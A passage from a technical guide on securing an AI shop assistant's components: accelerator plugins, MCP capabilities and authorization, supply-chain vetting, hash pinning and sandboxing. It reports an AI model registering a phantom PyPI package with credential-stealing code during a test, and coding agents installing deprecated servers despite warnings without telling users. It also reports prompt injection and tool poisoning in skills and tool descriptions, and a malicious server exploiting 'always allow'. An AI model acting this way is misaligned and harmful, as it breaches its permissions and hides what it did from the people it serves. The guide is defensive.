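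Permissive defaults let a vendor get a new chip running before it has written 50 functions, and they let vLLM's developers add a function to the interface without breaking every existing plugin. An operator can keep these benefits while checking for the functions it depends on. For example, a short start-up script can test whether the vendor's class defines its own request check and stop if it does not, although an empty function would pass this test.

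The choice of platform also needs a check. According to Wu, vLLM raises an error if two outside plugins both claim the hardware, but falls back to a stub that does nothing if no platform matches. AWS instead says in its *vLLM Integration Design Reference* that the first platform to claim compatibility is selected. Whichever account fits its version, the shop can name the one plugin it wants in the `VLLM_PLUGINS` setting and confirm in the start-up log that vLLM activated it.

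### Refusing, disabling and falling back in the Tenstorrent plugin

The chip maker Tenstorrent released a vLLM plugin in September 2026. Tenstorrent's accelerators form a mesh of chips that runs one compiled program, whereas on GPUs vLLM usually has the host coordinate the chips at every layer. vLLM's *Serving LLMs on Tenstorrent Hardware* explains how the plugin handles vLLM features that the mesh can't support in the usual way.

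The Tenstorrent plugin for vLLM rejects some settings at start-up. On GPUs, an operator uses flags to set tensor parallelism, which splits each layer across chips, and pipeline parallelism, which gives different layers to different chips. On Tenstorrent hardware, the model's code and the shape of the mesh determine the split, so the plugin rejects both flags. If it ignored them, vLLM would start normally and the operator would wrongly believe that the model was split as the flags specified.

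The plugin disables other features unless a model declares support for them. One is asynchronous decoding, in which the host prepares the next step while the device is still working on the current one. The plugin turns this off for any model that has not declared `supports_async_decode`. It does much the same with prefix caching, which reuses work on prompts that begin the same way. These are *capability declarations*, a component's own statements of which optional functions it supports. They record what the vendor believes about a model and don't prove that the features work.

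The plugin uses a *fallback*, a substitute path for when a component lacks a function or fails, for sampling, which is choosing the next token from the model's scores. The device can sample, but it can't apply bad-word filters, repetition penalties or masks that restrict which tokens are allowed. When any request in a batch needs one of these, the plugin moves the whole batch to vLLM's own sampler on the host, then switches back to the device when it can. The results are correct but take longer because the scores have to be sent back from the device. The switch also interrupts asynchronous decoding, so one request with a word filter can slow the others in its batch.

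A backend can sometimes keep a flag's purpose but change its mechanism, as it can with data parallelism. The flag `--data_parallel_size 4` normally starts four engine processes, each with its own devices. Some models on Tenstorrent's 32-chip Galaxy system run as one program across all the chips, so the plugin creates four queues inside one process instead. The start-up log records which arrangement the plugin chose. The single-process arrangement contains faults less well, because a crash stops all four queues.

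These queues could also produce a fault that pairwise testing can miss, because it required three conditions at once: one queue had a prompt waiting, memory was full, and another queue was still generating. At each step, all four queues must either read new prompts or generate tokens. Under these conditions, the scheduler chose a reading step, admitted nothing for lack of memory, and never ran the generating step that would have freed some. The plugin now retries such a step in generating mode.

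### Choosing a response

| Response | What the user gets | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse at start-up | An error before the service opens | The service stays down until somebody changes the settings |
| Disable the feature | The same answers, usually more slowly | Somebody relied on the feature and does not notice that it is off |
| Fall back | The requested result at extra cost | The substitute enforces fewer limits than the original, or has more authority |

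Suppose the shop filters bad words from its assistant's replies and the device can't apply the filter. Moving the batch to the host would keep both the service and the filter running. Disabling the filter would also keep the service running, but customers would see the words the shop meant to block, and nothing would report an error.

A host can choose by asking what the missing function does:

1. If it enforces a limit, such as who may call a tool or what a reply may contain, use a substitute only if it enforces the same limit. Otherwise refuse.
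2. If it changes the result, use a substitute that gives the result the caller asked for. If there is none, refuse that request.
3. If it affects only speed or convenience, disable it and record that in the log.
4. If nobody knows which of these applies, refuse.

The last line applies the principle of failing closed to a missing function instead of a failed check. The host should refuse as soon as it has the information to do so. The Tenstorrent plugin can reject a parallelism flag at start-up, but it rejects a request for the prompt's log-probabilities when the request arrives, because that option is set per request.

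A fallback must not have more authority than the function it replaces. If the refund server can't make a partial refund, the host shouldn't use an administrator's credential at the payment provider, even though that would work. The host can send the request to a member of staff instead.

### Capability declarations in MCP

The Model Context Protocol has a small mandatory core. Every implementation must support the basic message format, versioning and the patterns for exchanging messages. Nearly everything else, including tools, is optional, so the client and server need a way to communicate which features they support.

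Before the July specification of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the client and server exchanged their capabilities in an opening handshake. Each request now carries the client's capabilities, so the client can either send a `server/discover` request to learn what the server supports or call a tool directly. Granados compares the old and new messages in *MCP 2026 changes the rules* (2026).

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) forbids a server from relying on any capability that the client has not declared. If the server needs an undeclared capability to process a request, it must return error −32021 with a list of what is missing. Suppose the refund server is designed to ask customers why they are returning an item. It would do this through what MCP calls *elicitation*, in which the server sends a question and the host shows it to the user. The shop does not want a vendor's questions in its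 chat window, so its host does not declare elicitation. If the server can't proceed without the answer, it must return the error.

If a request fails because the host has not declared a capability, the host should not add that capability and retry, because the vendor would then be deciding what the shop offers. The host sends its declarations with each request, so it can declare elicitation to one server and nothing to another. Declarations also do not grant permission: when a server declares tools, the host still decides which of them the model may call.

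The Model Context Protocol's *Versioning and Compatibility* (2026) requires a server to reject a version it doesn't support and list the ones it does, and recommends that the client retry with a version they share. A client that supports both generations of the protocol also tries the old handshake if a modern request fails in a way it doesn't recognise. This helps with old servers, but the older protocol lacks the header that carries a tool's name. If the shop's gateway authorises refunds by reading that header, the shop should make the new version mandatory for the refund server and have the gateway refuse any request without the header.

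### Extensions with their own versions

MCP's designers now put many new functions, such as interactive screens, long-running tasks and the skills that a server can publish, into *extensions*, which are optional additions with their own identifiers and versions. The Model Context Protocol's *MCP Extensions* states that extensions are always off until a developer enables them, so a host that never enables the skills extension does not take vendors' instructions through it.

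If only one side supports an extension, that side must either fall back to the core protocol or reject the request. A server that offers an interactive order form should still return useful text to a client that cannot display the form. A server that depends on an authentication extension may reject clients that lack it. Both cases fit the rule above, since the form is a convenience and authentication enforces a limit.

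A breaking change to an extension, such as renaming a field or changing what it means, requires a new identifier. Otherwise both sides could declare the same extension and interpret its messages differently. Designers may want to try a function outside the core first. In the Model Context Protocol, for example, long-running tasks began as an experimental core feature in November 2025. Use in production led to a redesign and a move to an extension, and anyone who had built on the first design had to migrate. For features that remain in the core, the protocol now allows at least twelve months between deprecation and removal.

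The Model Context Protocol's *Extensions* describes further limits in the protocol's Python developer kit. Nothing can add an extension to a server after the program creates it. An extension can't replace a core method, and if two extensions define the same new method, the kit raises an error instead of letting the later definition replace the earlier one. However, a server-side extension may intercept every tool call and change its result, so an operator that installs one for logging should check that it does nothing else.

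### Whether authorization should be mandatory

The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) makes authorization optional, but servers reached over the web should follow its rules. The rules build on OAuth, a standard in which a separate authorization server issues tokens that grant limited access. Many of the rules are mandatory for any server that adopts them. For example, the server must check that each token was issued for it, and it must not accept or pass on any other token.

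The case for a stricter protocol rests largely on what happens when people have a choice. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, found 7,973 live servers on the internet. Their access controls were:

| Access control | Share of servers |
|---|---|
| None | 40.55% |
| OAuth | 30.45% |
| Fixed token or API key | 29.00% |

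Most of the open servers that Zhou and colleagues sampled were tests or demonstrations with no apparent sensitive data, so 40% overstates the share that could do serious harm. But one was a company's customer database that its owner had meant for internal use. Anyone who could connect could read more than 5,000 records with names, addresses and phone numbers. A mandatory check would have protected the owner from this oversight.

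Other open servers may allow more than reading. *Exposed by Design* (2026) counted 687 tools, across 640 servers, that advertised the ability to run system commands and required no credentials. The count relies on the tools' names and descriptions. Of the 414 servers that the auditors tested more closely, 380 lacked OAuth. Some of those used fixed tokens or API keys, but the tokens were often predictable or empty.

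Some tool servers don't need OAuth, which is a reason not to require it of all of them. A host can start a local server as a program on the same machine and exchange messages with it directly, with no network connection for a stranger to use. Under the protocol, such a server should take credentials from its environment instead of using the web authorization procedure. A server that publishes train times has no private accounts to protect. Requiring OAuth of both kinds of server would exclude useful suppliers and add little safety.

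Making a function mandatory also doesn't ensure that developers implement it well. Zhou and colleagues tested 119 servers that used OAuth and found at least one flaw in every one, 325 in total. They included only servers that let new clients register automatically and that they could test from end to end, so the result may not hold for all OAuth servers. Still, the findings show that a server can support authorization and let an attacker take over accounts.

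The same dispute arises in the rest of the protocol. In *Compatibility at a Cost*, Yang, Bai and Lu (2026) counted 275 clauses in the June 2025 specification. Only 59 (21.5%) were unconditional requirements, 78 applied only in certain circumstances, and 138 were recommendations or permissions. They argue that the designers left many clauses optional to accommodate very different agents, and that developers then skipped clauses whose absence attackers can exploit. For example, one clause recommends that a server notify the client when its list of tools changes. The TypeScript developer kit sent this notice but the Python kit did not, so a server built with the Python kit could change a tool's description without any alert.

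Making that notice mandatory would help with honest servers whose developers forgot to implement it. A malicious server could still leave it out, so to detect changes the client has to fetch the definitions and compare them with the ones it approved. Making a safety function mandatory is most useful when the other side can check that it works.

A host can test authorization fairly well by sending a harmless request without a token and seeing whether the server refuses it. The most defensible rule is that any server a stranger can reach must authenticate its callers if it holds private data or can change anything. The rule should also require a deliberate setting to run a server without authentication. The shop can apply this rule to its vendors without waiting for the protocol to change.

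### Decisions for the shop's assistant

The shop can now decide which functions it needs from each component. It allows few optional functions, and it is strictest with the document converter, which runs in the host's process with the host's full privileges. The shop keeps the converter from downloading images linked in a document, because processing receipts doesn't require them.

Three conditions can still change between conversations: whether the payment method allows partial refunds, whether a receipt is a scan that the converter can't read, and whether sampling runs on the device or the host. These give eight combinations, few enough for the shop to test them all. The tests show that each path runs, but a backend can still compute wrong numbers.

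| Component | Function | Decision | If it is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund server | Rejects calls without a valid token | Mandatory | The host does not connect |
| Refund server | July 2026 version of MCP | Mandatory | The host refuses and does not try the older version |
| Refund server | Partial refunds | Optional | A member of staff handles the request |
| Refund server | Long-running tasks | Optional | The host makes an ordinary call with a time limit |
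| Refund server | Elicitation, interactive screens and skills | Not used | Nothing changes, since the host never declares them |
| Document converter | Text from ordinary PDF files | Mandatory | The host disables receipt uploads |
| Document converter | Text from scanned receipts | Optional | The assistant asks the customer to type the order number |
| Accelerator backend | Its own checks on requests and quantization formats | Mandatory | The engine does not start |
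| Accelerator backend | Token masks that keep tool calls within their schema | Mandatory, on the device or the host | The batch moves to the host's sampler; if that fails too, the host refuses the request |
| Accelerator backend | A parallelism setting that the operator has chosen | Mandatory once chosen | The engine does not start |
| Accelerator backend | Asynchronous decoding and prefix caching | Optional | The engine disables them and logs the change |

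## Choosing, pinning and updating components

The shop knows which functions it needs from a document converter and now has to choose one. A public *registry*, a catalogue from which anyone can install software, may list several converters with similar names. After choosing, the shop also has to make sure that it is still running the same code next month.

*Pinning* fixes a component to one reviewed version, identified by a cryptographic hash. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns any file into a short, fixed-length string. Changing one character of the file changes the string, and nobody has found a practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 hash.

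The work goes in this order:

1. Identify the publisher, meaning whoever controls the account, repository or network address.
2. Obtain the code, or establish that nobody outside the publisher can see it.
3. Review the code and any text that will reach the model. Do this before the first run, because some malware acts as soon as a server starts.
4. Record a hash of the files that the reviewer read.
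5. Approve that hash for a stated purpose, and have the host refuse anything else.
6. Review again when the code, the instructions or the owner changes.

Step 4 is easy to get wrong because the source code on a project's GitHub page and the package in a registry are separate copies, and a publisher can upload a package that differs from the source. If the shop reads the GitHub copy but pins the registry copy, it has pinned code that nobody reviewed.

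### Establishing who the publisher is

A familiar name is weak evidence of who wrote a component. An attacker can register a tool server under a name one character away from a popular one, and an agent that finds its own tools may install the attacker's server, as *package security problems for ai agents* (2026) warns. Language models also invent package names, which attackers can then register.

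An unclaimed package name goes to whoever registers it first. *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* (Trent, 2026) describes an accident that Anthropic disclosed in July. During a security test whose isolation from the internet had failed, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 read setup instructions naming a Python package that did not exist. The model registered the name on PyPI, the main Python registry, and published credential-stealing code under it. Fifteen real systems ran the package during the hour or so it was available.

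A stranger can also gain control of a genuine component. npm, the main JavaScript registry, lets a package accept releases automatically from a named code repository. If the original owner gives up the repository's name, somebody else can claim it and publish new versions of the package. The Hacker News' *GitHub Tightens npm Publishing After Flaw Left 1,500+ Packages Vulnerable to Hijacking* (2026) reports that this left more than 1,500 packages open to hijacking. GitHub, which owns npm, now cancels the link between a package and a repository if nobody validates it within 48 hours.

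Remote servers have the same problem with network addresses. The security company OX Security examined 15,465 MCP servers in three public registries. More than 2% of their 5,095 distinct hostnames no longer led to a server, and some of the domains were for sale (Infosecurity Magazine, *MCP Is Creating Major Governance Gaps, Researchers Warn*). A buyer could impersonate the former server and receive calls from every host still configured with its address.

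The shop can avoid most of these traps by copying the package name or address from the payment vendor's own documentation. It should also record who controls the account or domain on the day of approval, because a change of owner is a reason to review again even if the code stays the same.

### Abandoned servers that coding agents install

Developers increasingly leave the choice of component to a coding agent. In November 2026, Help Net Security's *AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched* described what Glow Labs, a security company's research group, found in transcripts of sessions where agents made this choice. For example, when a user asked for "a GitHub MCP", an agent installed an old reference server from Anthropic instead of the server that GitHub maintains. The old server's repository is an archive, with a notice that it will receive no security updates.

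Glow Labs studied sessions in which an agent installed or suggested an abandoned server. In 98% of them, the agent appeared to have taken the name from its training data, and in the rest the user had asked for the old package. The pattern appeared with models from Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. Because Glow Labs looked only at these sessions, the 98% figure doesn't measure how often agents install or suggest abandoned servers.

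The old servers contain four serious flaws that nobody plans to fix. The worst is in a server that lets an agent control a web browser, where injected text can cause commands to run on the developer's machine. Glow Labs has seen no attacks that use it, but npm downloads of the abandoned packages have exceeded 17.3 million since July 2025. The usual tools miss the flaws because they have no CVE numbers, the identifiers that vulnerability scanners look up, and because a server that an agent starts on demand never appears in a project's list of dependencies.

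A deprecation warning doesn't reliably stop an agent from installing a package. In one session the agent checked npm, read that the package was deprecated, installed it anyway and did not tell the user. npm lets owners remove a package only when no other public package depends on it, one person owns it, and its weekly downloads are below 300. The old GitHub server had 185,239 downloads in a week and six owners, so they cannot withdraw it.

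Pinning would make matters worse here by keeping the shop on a version with known flaws. The approval record should therefore include the component's maintainer and the date of their last fix. An agent may propose a component, but the installer should accept only components on the shop's approved list. Trent recommends enforcing this by routing package installs through an internal proxy.

### Reviewing instructions as well as code

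*Plug and Pray*, OX Security's largest study, suggests that a reviewer who reads only the code will miss much of the danger. According to Infosecurity Magazine, OX analysed 542,207 open-source components between July and October 2026, tracking suspicious npm packages, PyPI packages, MCP servers and skills. Of the MCP servers it flagged, 22% contained prompt injection or tool poisoning, which hides instructions in a tool's description, and 16% ran code on installation or import. For flagged skills, the figures were 26% and 0%. OX also found that 44% of skills, apparently of the flagged ones, contained instructions for the agent to send data out.

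Other figures bear on the earlier steps of the procedure:

| OX's finding | Consequence for an operator |
|---|---|
| OX could identify a source owner for 70% of MCP servers, against 93% of npm packages | Step 1 fails for about three servers in ten |
| 67% of MCP servers ran on the publisher's infrastructure | Nobody outside can check the running code |
| 82% were malicious in the first version that OX observed | There is no clean version to compare them with |

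The 82% presumably covers only the MCP servers that OX judged malicious, since it can't describe MCP servers in general. The first version OX observed may not be the first that the publisher released, because the study lasted only four months. If the figure is roughly right, comparing each update with its predecessor would catch fewer than one malicious server in five, so the first review matters most. OX has an interest in alarming numbers, since it sells security products and argues in the same report that traditional ones are poorly suited to AI components.

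Harmful code can also look ordinary. A malicious npm package for Postmark, a service that sends email for developers, contained one extra line that copied every message to the attacker. According to Semgrep's *So the first malicious MCP server has been found on npm*, the package had no obfuscated code and stole no passwords. A reviewer looking for signs of malware could easily miss the extra line. A reviewer of the shop's converter would do better to check where the contents of a receipt can go. The converter should return text to the host, and any line that sends the text elsewhere needs an explanation.

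### How many skills on ClawHub were malicious

ClawHub is the public registry of skills for OpenClaw, a personal AI agent. In early 2026, several groups searched it for malicious skills, and their counts differ widely.

The security company Koi counted 341 malicious skills in late January, according to Intelligibberish's *OpenClaw's Supply Chain Collapse* (2026). Snyk, another security company, used human reviewers to confirm 76 malicious payloads in a sample from ClawHub and a second registry, skills.sh. Obot's *The New Supply Chain Frontier* gives the size of that sample. SpiderRating's *State of MCP Security 2026* reported 42 confirmed cases from the company's own scan. Trent cites a later analysis of nearly 100,000 skills, which his summary suggests did not all come from ClawHub.

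| Search | Skills examined | Malicious | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koi | 2,857 | 341 | 11.9% |
| Snyk | 3,984 | 76 payloads | about 1.9% |
| SpiderRating | 10,198 | 42 | 0.4% |
| Analysis cited by Trent | Nearly 100,000 | 157 | about 0.2% |

The counts are hard to compare because the registry was growing fast, the samples differ, searches made after a clean-up find fewer cases, and the groups didn't share a definition of malicious. Intelligibberish cites a still higher count, 1,184 by March, and calls it one skill in five, but that is 11% of the 10,700 skills it gives for the registry a few weeks earlier. The safest conclusion is that malicious skills made up between a fraction of 1% and about 12% of the registry, depending on the date and the definition.

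Some headlines used a much larger figure, which counts skills with any security flaw. Snyk found at least one flaw in 1,467 skills, or 36.82% of its sample. These flaws include careless handling of passwords by honest authors.

In the ClawHavoc campaign, the skills' instructions told agents to download and run a separate program that stole browser passwords, keys and cryptocurrency wallets. A hash of the skill would have covered the instructions but not the program, which the attacker could replace at any time. A reviewer should therefore reject a component that fetches code when it runs, or have the publisher include that code in the package so that the hash covers it. Each library the package depends on also needs its own recorded hash.

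Checking who published each skill would also have helped. According to Trent, one attacker was behind more than half of the 157 malicious skills in the larger analysis and used a template to imitate known brands.

### What a scanner can tell the operator

Nobody can read 10,000 skills by hand, so registries and large companies use scanners. The scanner in *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026) combines fixed rules with language models that judge the text, and applies eight policies drawn from a manual review of hundreds of skills. After the ClawHub findings, Cisco released an open-source scanner that also analyses a skill's behaviour, according to Intelligibberish's *341 Malicious Skills Found on ClawHub* (2026).

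Suppose 1% of 10,000 components are malicious. A scanner detects 95% of the malicious ones and raises a false alarm on 2% of the harmless ones:

| | Malicious | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 95 | 198 | 293 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 9,702 | 9,707 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

About two-thirds of the alarms are false, although the scanner is wrong about only 2% of harmless components, because there are 99 harmless components for every malicious one. By Bayes' rule,

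$$P(\text{malicious}\mid\text{flagged})=\frac{0.01\times 0.95}{0.01\times 0.95+0.99\times 0.02}\approx 0.32.$$

If only 0.4% of components are malicious, as in SpiderRating's count, 16% of the same scanner's alarms are correct. In SpiderRating's own scan, 42 of the 552 skills first flagged were confirmed, or about 8%.

Scanners that look for vulnerabilities instead of malice also produce many doubtful alarms. In Trend Micro's *Hunt Them All*, an AI agent reported 17,558 vulnerabilities in the code of MCP servers, and a second pass kept just over 15,000. A different model examined 2,287 of those and kept 438, fewer than one in five, which people then reviewed by hand. Mitchell (2026) reports in *Island flags security concerns in nearly half of MCP servers* that the security company Island had findings on 49% of 33,563 server builds but classed none of the findings as a confirmed vulnerability.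 An operator who blocked every build with a finding would therefore exclude about half of them.

Scanning is still worth doing. In the worked example, 1 in 100 components is malicious before scanning, compared with about 1 in 1,900 of those that pass. Scanning also reduces the number that people need to read from 10,000 to 293. At half an hour each, reading those 293 would take one person nearly four weeks.

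The five missed components are a bigger problem than they appear in the table, because an attacker can run a public scanner before publishing and adjust the component until it passes. The 95% detection rate won't hold against such an attacker. The shop has only one plugin to install, so it can run the scanner and also have a person read the code, whatever the scan finds.

### Checking that the pin holds

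A version tag does not reliably pin a component, because it can be redirected to different code. In March 2026 an attacker used stolen credentials to take over the GitHub component that runs Trivy, a popular vulnerability scanner. *Trivy Security Scanner GitHub Actions Breached* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that the attacker redirected 75 of the component's 76 version tags to code that stole passwords and keys. Users who had requested a specific older version received the malicious code instead. A full hash would have kept pointing to the original code. Some MCP servers are set up even more loosely, with the label `@latest`, which fetches the newest package every time the agent loads, according to Help Net Security's account of Noma's research.

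A hash protects the host only if the host checks it against what it installed. In September 2026 the security company AIR disclosed that four coding agents (Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini CLI) skipped this check, a flaw it named Plugin4Shell. Plugin marketplaces pinned each plugin to a *commit*, a snapshot of a project's files that the version-control program Git identifies by a 40-character hash. AIR's *Plugin4Shell* explains that each agent requested the pinned commit but never checked that it had received it.

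Git can confuse a branch name with a commit hash. Someone who controlled a plugin's repository could use this to make the agent install different code while still reporting the approved commit. This could happen even if the marketplace's review and pin were both sound. *Plugin4Shell* (Constantin, 2026) attributes the failure to the agent's installer and gives a one-line fix, which checks the commit actually present after the download and stops if it differs from the pin.

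The flaw also reached plugins that people had installed long before. Claude Code and Codex update plugins in the background by default, so when a marketplace moved its pin to a newer version, the substitution could happen without a click, as Help Net Security's *Zero-click RCE vulnerability hit four major AI coding agents, two remain unpatched* (2026) explains. AIR built working demonstrations against all four agents in May and told the vendors in June. They responded differently:

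| Agent | Response |
|---|---|
| Claude Code | Anthropic fixed it in version 2.1.179, released on 16 June |
| Codex | OpenAI fixed it in version 0.146.0 |
| GitHub Copilot | No fix reported by late September |
| Gemini CLI | Google is retiring the program, will not fix it and directs users to its newer agent, Antigravity |

GitHub replied that its platform blocks branch names that imitate a commit's hash. According to ilsoftware.it's *Plugin4Shell, falla zero-click negli agenti AI*, the researchers answered that Copilot also accepts plugins from other hosting services. AIR points out that limiting a marketplace to plugins hosted on GitHub would exclude services the agents officially support and would not help Gemini CLI, which fails in a slightly different way. AIR sells its own marketplace and filter, and says Plugin4Shell affected neither. AIR's main technical claim has outside support,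 since Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026) found that OpenAI's public changelog for 0.146.0 includes verifying the commit of Git plugins.

The shop's start-up script can hash the converter's files on disk, compare the result with the approval record, and refuse to load the converter if the two differ or the record is missing. The operator then doesn't have to trust the installer for this check.

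### When the component runs on the publisher's servers

The refund server runs on the vendor's machines, so the shop has no files to hash. The vendor might share its source code, but the shop couldn't tell whether the server runs that code or something newer.

The shop can pin the tool definitions. On approval, the host puts each definition into a standard form, with the fields in a fixed order and no stray spaces, and records its hash:

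$$h=\mathrm{SHA256}(\mathrm{standard\ form\ of\ the\ definition}).$$

The hash should cover each tool's name, description, schemas and annotations. Each time the host fetches the definitions, it recomputes the hashes and hides from the model any tool whose hash has changed. A new tool has no approved hash, so it stays hidden until somebody reviews it. Hashing each tool separately lets the unchanged tools keep working, so order lookups, for example, can continue while someone reviews a changed refund tool. The host can do the same for skills that a server publishes.

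This would have stopped the WhatsApp demonstration described earlier, and it works even when a server sends no notice of a change.

An approval should specify both the tool and what it may be used on. In OX's test of Claude Code running Haiku 3.5, a malicious server asked for a harmless file, and the user chose "always allow". The server then asked for a file of passwords and got it without another prompt. According to Infosecurity Magazine's summary, Anthropic responded that the permission works as documented. Pinning the tool's definition would not have helped, because the server used the same tool both times.

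Pinning a definition also doesn't reveal changes in the code behind it. The vendor could start keeping customers' addresses, or change how it rounds refunds, without altering the definition. The shop can repeat a few trial calls on a test order every day and compare the results with those it recorded at approval. This would reveal the new rounding, but not that the vendor was keeping addresses. For protection against changes the trial calls can't reveal, the shop depends on sending little data and on the vendor's written commitments.

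### Updating without losing the review

Pinning a component blocks good changes as well as bad ones, so somebody has to look for updates, read the differences between the approved version and the new one, repeat the contract tests and record a new hash. The host should turn off automatic updates for pinned components, or an update will replace the reviewed code before anyone has read the new version.

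Waiting a few days before a routine update gives other people time to discover that a release is malicious, but it also leaves known flaws unpatched for longer. The shop might wait a week before installing ordinary releases. When a release fixes a flaw that affects the shop, it might read the changes and install the release the same day.

Release notes don't reliably show which updates are urgent. According to Digital Matters, the notes for Claude Code 2.1.179 described connection drops, scrolling and loading speed but didn't mention the Plugin4Shell fix. An operator who installed only releases labelled as security fixes would have skipped that version. Operators can avoid relying on the label by setting a maximum age for every pin, such as a month.

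### Open registries and curated stores

An open registry accepts components from anyone, so small projects can publish without asking permission and maintainers can release fixes within minutes. Outsiders can also examine the whole catalogue, which allowed several groups to check ClawHub. But each user has to vet the components themselves.

A curated store checks the publisher and the code before it lists a component, and it can reject imitations of known names. This checking helps a company whose staff install hundreds of components and cannot read all their code. The checks also delay updates, and the store's operator decides which suppliers get customers.

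Many catalogues that call themselves marketplaces do little vetting. Box recounts that researchers submitted a malicious test entry to eleven MCP marketplaces and nine accepted it. According to The Hacker News' *Welcome to the Jungle* (2026), OX found no vetting by marketplaces across the 15,465 servers it examined. As an experiment, AIR published its own malicious plugin, which reached more than 26,000 agents before it was removed.

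Even a careful store can distribute unsafe extensions. In 2025 Koi found serious flaws in three official extensions in Anthropic's own marketplace, for Chrome, iMessage and Apple Notes. Hostile text on a web page could have led to commands running on the user's computer. Infosecurity Magazine's *Claude Desktop Extensions Vulnerable to Web-Based Prompt Injection* reports that Anthropic fixed all three. Checking identities would not have found the flaws, because the publisher was genuine and had introduced them by mistake.

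The shop is better off searching open registries but installing only from its own approved list, with a stored copy of each reviewed package. The list is short enough for one person to maintain. A large company needs the same arrangement on a larger scale, in effect a curated store for its own staff. In either case, delisting a component prevents new installations but does not affect copies already in use.

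### Written agreements under the EU AI Act

Article 25(4) of the EU AI Act will require the provider of a high-risk AI system to have a written agreement with any third party that supplies tools, services, components or processes for it. The provider is usually the company that develops the system or markets it under its own name. Both parties must specify in the agreement the information, capabilities, technical access and other assistance that the provider needs to comply with the Act, judged by the "generally acknowledged state of the art". The EU's AI Office may recommend voluntary model terms.

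The duty does not cover third parties that release tools or components, other than general-purpose AI models, to the public under a free and open-source licence. According to a recital in the Act's explanatory preamble, components offered for a price or otherwise monetised should not benefit from the Act's open-source exceptions. A vendor that sells support for an open-source tool server may therefore need an agreement.

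The EU's amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed the high-risk duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for systems in listed areas of use, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates. The National Law Review reported the new dates in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

An assistant that answers questions about orders and pays refunds is unlikely to count as high-risk, so Article 25(4) probably won't bind the shop. A lender that used similar software to assess borrowers would have to comply. The shop can still ask its refund vendor for comparable terms: notice before the code or tool definitions change, disclosure of the countries where customer data goes, a test account, and prompt warning of a breach. If the vendor changes the server without notice, these terms give the shop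 a claim against it, but they don't let the shop detect the change.

The open-source converter's developers, by contrast, have no agreement with the shop and may never answer an email, but the shop can read all of the code and pin the version it uses.

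## Running components in isolation with limited credentials

A reviewer can read every line of the document converter's code and still miss a bug that a damaged or malicious PDF triggers. The shop therefore has to limit in advance how far the damage from such a bug could spread. How far it spreads depends on where the converter runs and which *credentials* (passwords, keys and access tokens) it can obtain.

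### Why an interface does not contain a plugin

The host calls the converter through a function that takes a file and returns text. The function specifies the input and output but doesn't limit what the converter does during the call. The converter's code runs inside the host's *process*, a running program with its own memory. Operating systems grant file, memory and network access to processes, not to the individual libraries inside them. If the converter tries to open the file that holds the payment keys, the operating system treats the request as coming from the host.

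The converter could even replace one of the host's functions, such as the one that checks who owns an order. It can also do damage by accident, because a crash in its compiled code stops the whole host and every customer's conversation.

*Malicious Claude Code Extension Served in Cursor Supply Chain Attack* (Arghire, 2026) describes a tampered copy of Anthropic's extension for the code editor Cursor. The copy surveyed the user's machine and tried to open a reverse SSH tunnel, an outgoing connection through which an outsider can log in. Rules for how an extension and an editor exchange data don't restrict either action. A limit on outgoing connections could have blocked the tunnel.

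### Six places to run a component

| Where the code runs | What it can still reach | Cost | Faults it stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the host's process | Everything the host can reach | Almost none | Only errors that the host's code catches |
| Separate process | Files and addresses open to its user account | Starts in milliseconds; somebody must write the message exchange | Crashes, and reads of the host's memory if it has its own account |
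| Container | Files and network that the operator allows, and the shared kernel | Usually starts within about a second; somebody must build and patch an image | The above, and access to the operator's other files |
| WebAssembly runtime | Only the functions and folders that the host supplies | Starts quickly; the code must compile to WebAssembly and may run more slowly | Direct use of files, network and system calls |
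| Small virtual machine | Its own kernel and the devices that the operator attaches | Reserved memory, a longer start and a second operating system to patch | Most attacks on the kernel, since the component has its own |
| Remote server | Data that the host sends, and whatever its credentials open | Network delay, outages and fees | Any direct access to the operator's machine |

Moving a component to a separate process helps less if the process keeps the host's user account, because the component can still open the same files. The shop should give the converter its own account with access to nothing else.

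A *container* gives a program its own view of files, processes and the network, but it shares the machine's *kernel*, the core of the operating system. CVE-2024-21626, a flaw in the widely used container program runc, let a specially crafted container reach the files of the machine it ran on (Rashidi, 2026, *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*). The developers have patched it, but an operator who relies on containers has to keep installing such patches. A small virtual machine adds a second barrier because an attacker who takes over its kernel still has to break out of the virtual machine.

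WebAssembly is a compact instruction format that a runtime executes. A WebAssembly program can't open a file or a network connection unless the runtime supplies a function for it. The personal agent IronClaw runs its tools in a WebAssembly sandbox, with access to one workspace folder and a list of permitted web addresses. Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, note that the sandbox covers only tools that IronClaw calls directly, not those it reaches through an MCP server.

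The table's ranking is based on how the mechanisms work, because few measured comparisons exist. Rashidi surveyed 39 papers and found that researchers almost never test isolation designs and permission systems against one another on a shared benchmark. A sandbox's configuration may matter as much as the choice of sandbox. One of the surveyed benchmarks plants known weaknesses in containers, such as a wrongly assigned privilege, and its results show that capable language models can find and exploit them.

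Finding out what a component needs often takes the most work. An operator who does this work can list the files and addresses the component may use. This is safer than forbidding a few dangerous commands, because anything the list's author forgot stays blocked. One study in Rashidi's survey tested 1,709 lists of forbidden commands from GitHub and found ways around 69.0% to 98.6% of them, depending on the type of bypass. For MCP servers, the research system AgentBound automatically derives a permission policy from the server's source code, which gives a reviewer a draft to correct.

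### Why accelerator backends stay with the engine

The accelerator backend is harder to separate from the program that calls it. Suppose a model has 60 layers, each layer needs 10 operations, and the inference engine produces 50 tokens a second. The engine then makes

$$60\times 10\times 50 = 30{,}000$$

requests to the backend every second. If each request had to cross between two processes and the round trip took 20 microseconds, the crossings alone would take 0.6 seconds out of every second. Engines can group operations to make fewer requests, but the engine and backend also share the model's weights and the cache of earlier tokens in the device's memory. The backend needs the chip's driver too, and part of the driver usually runs in the kernel, beneath any process or container.

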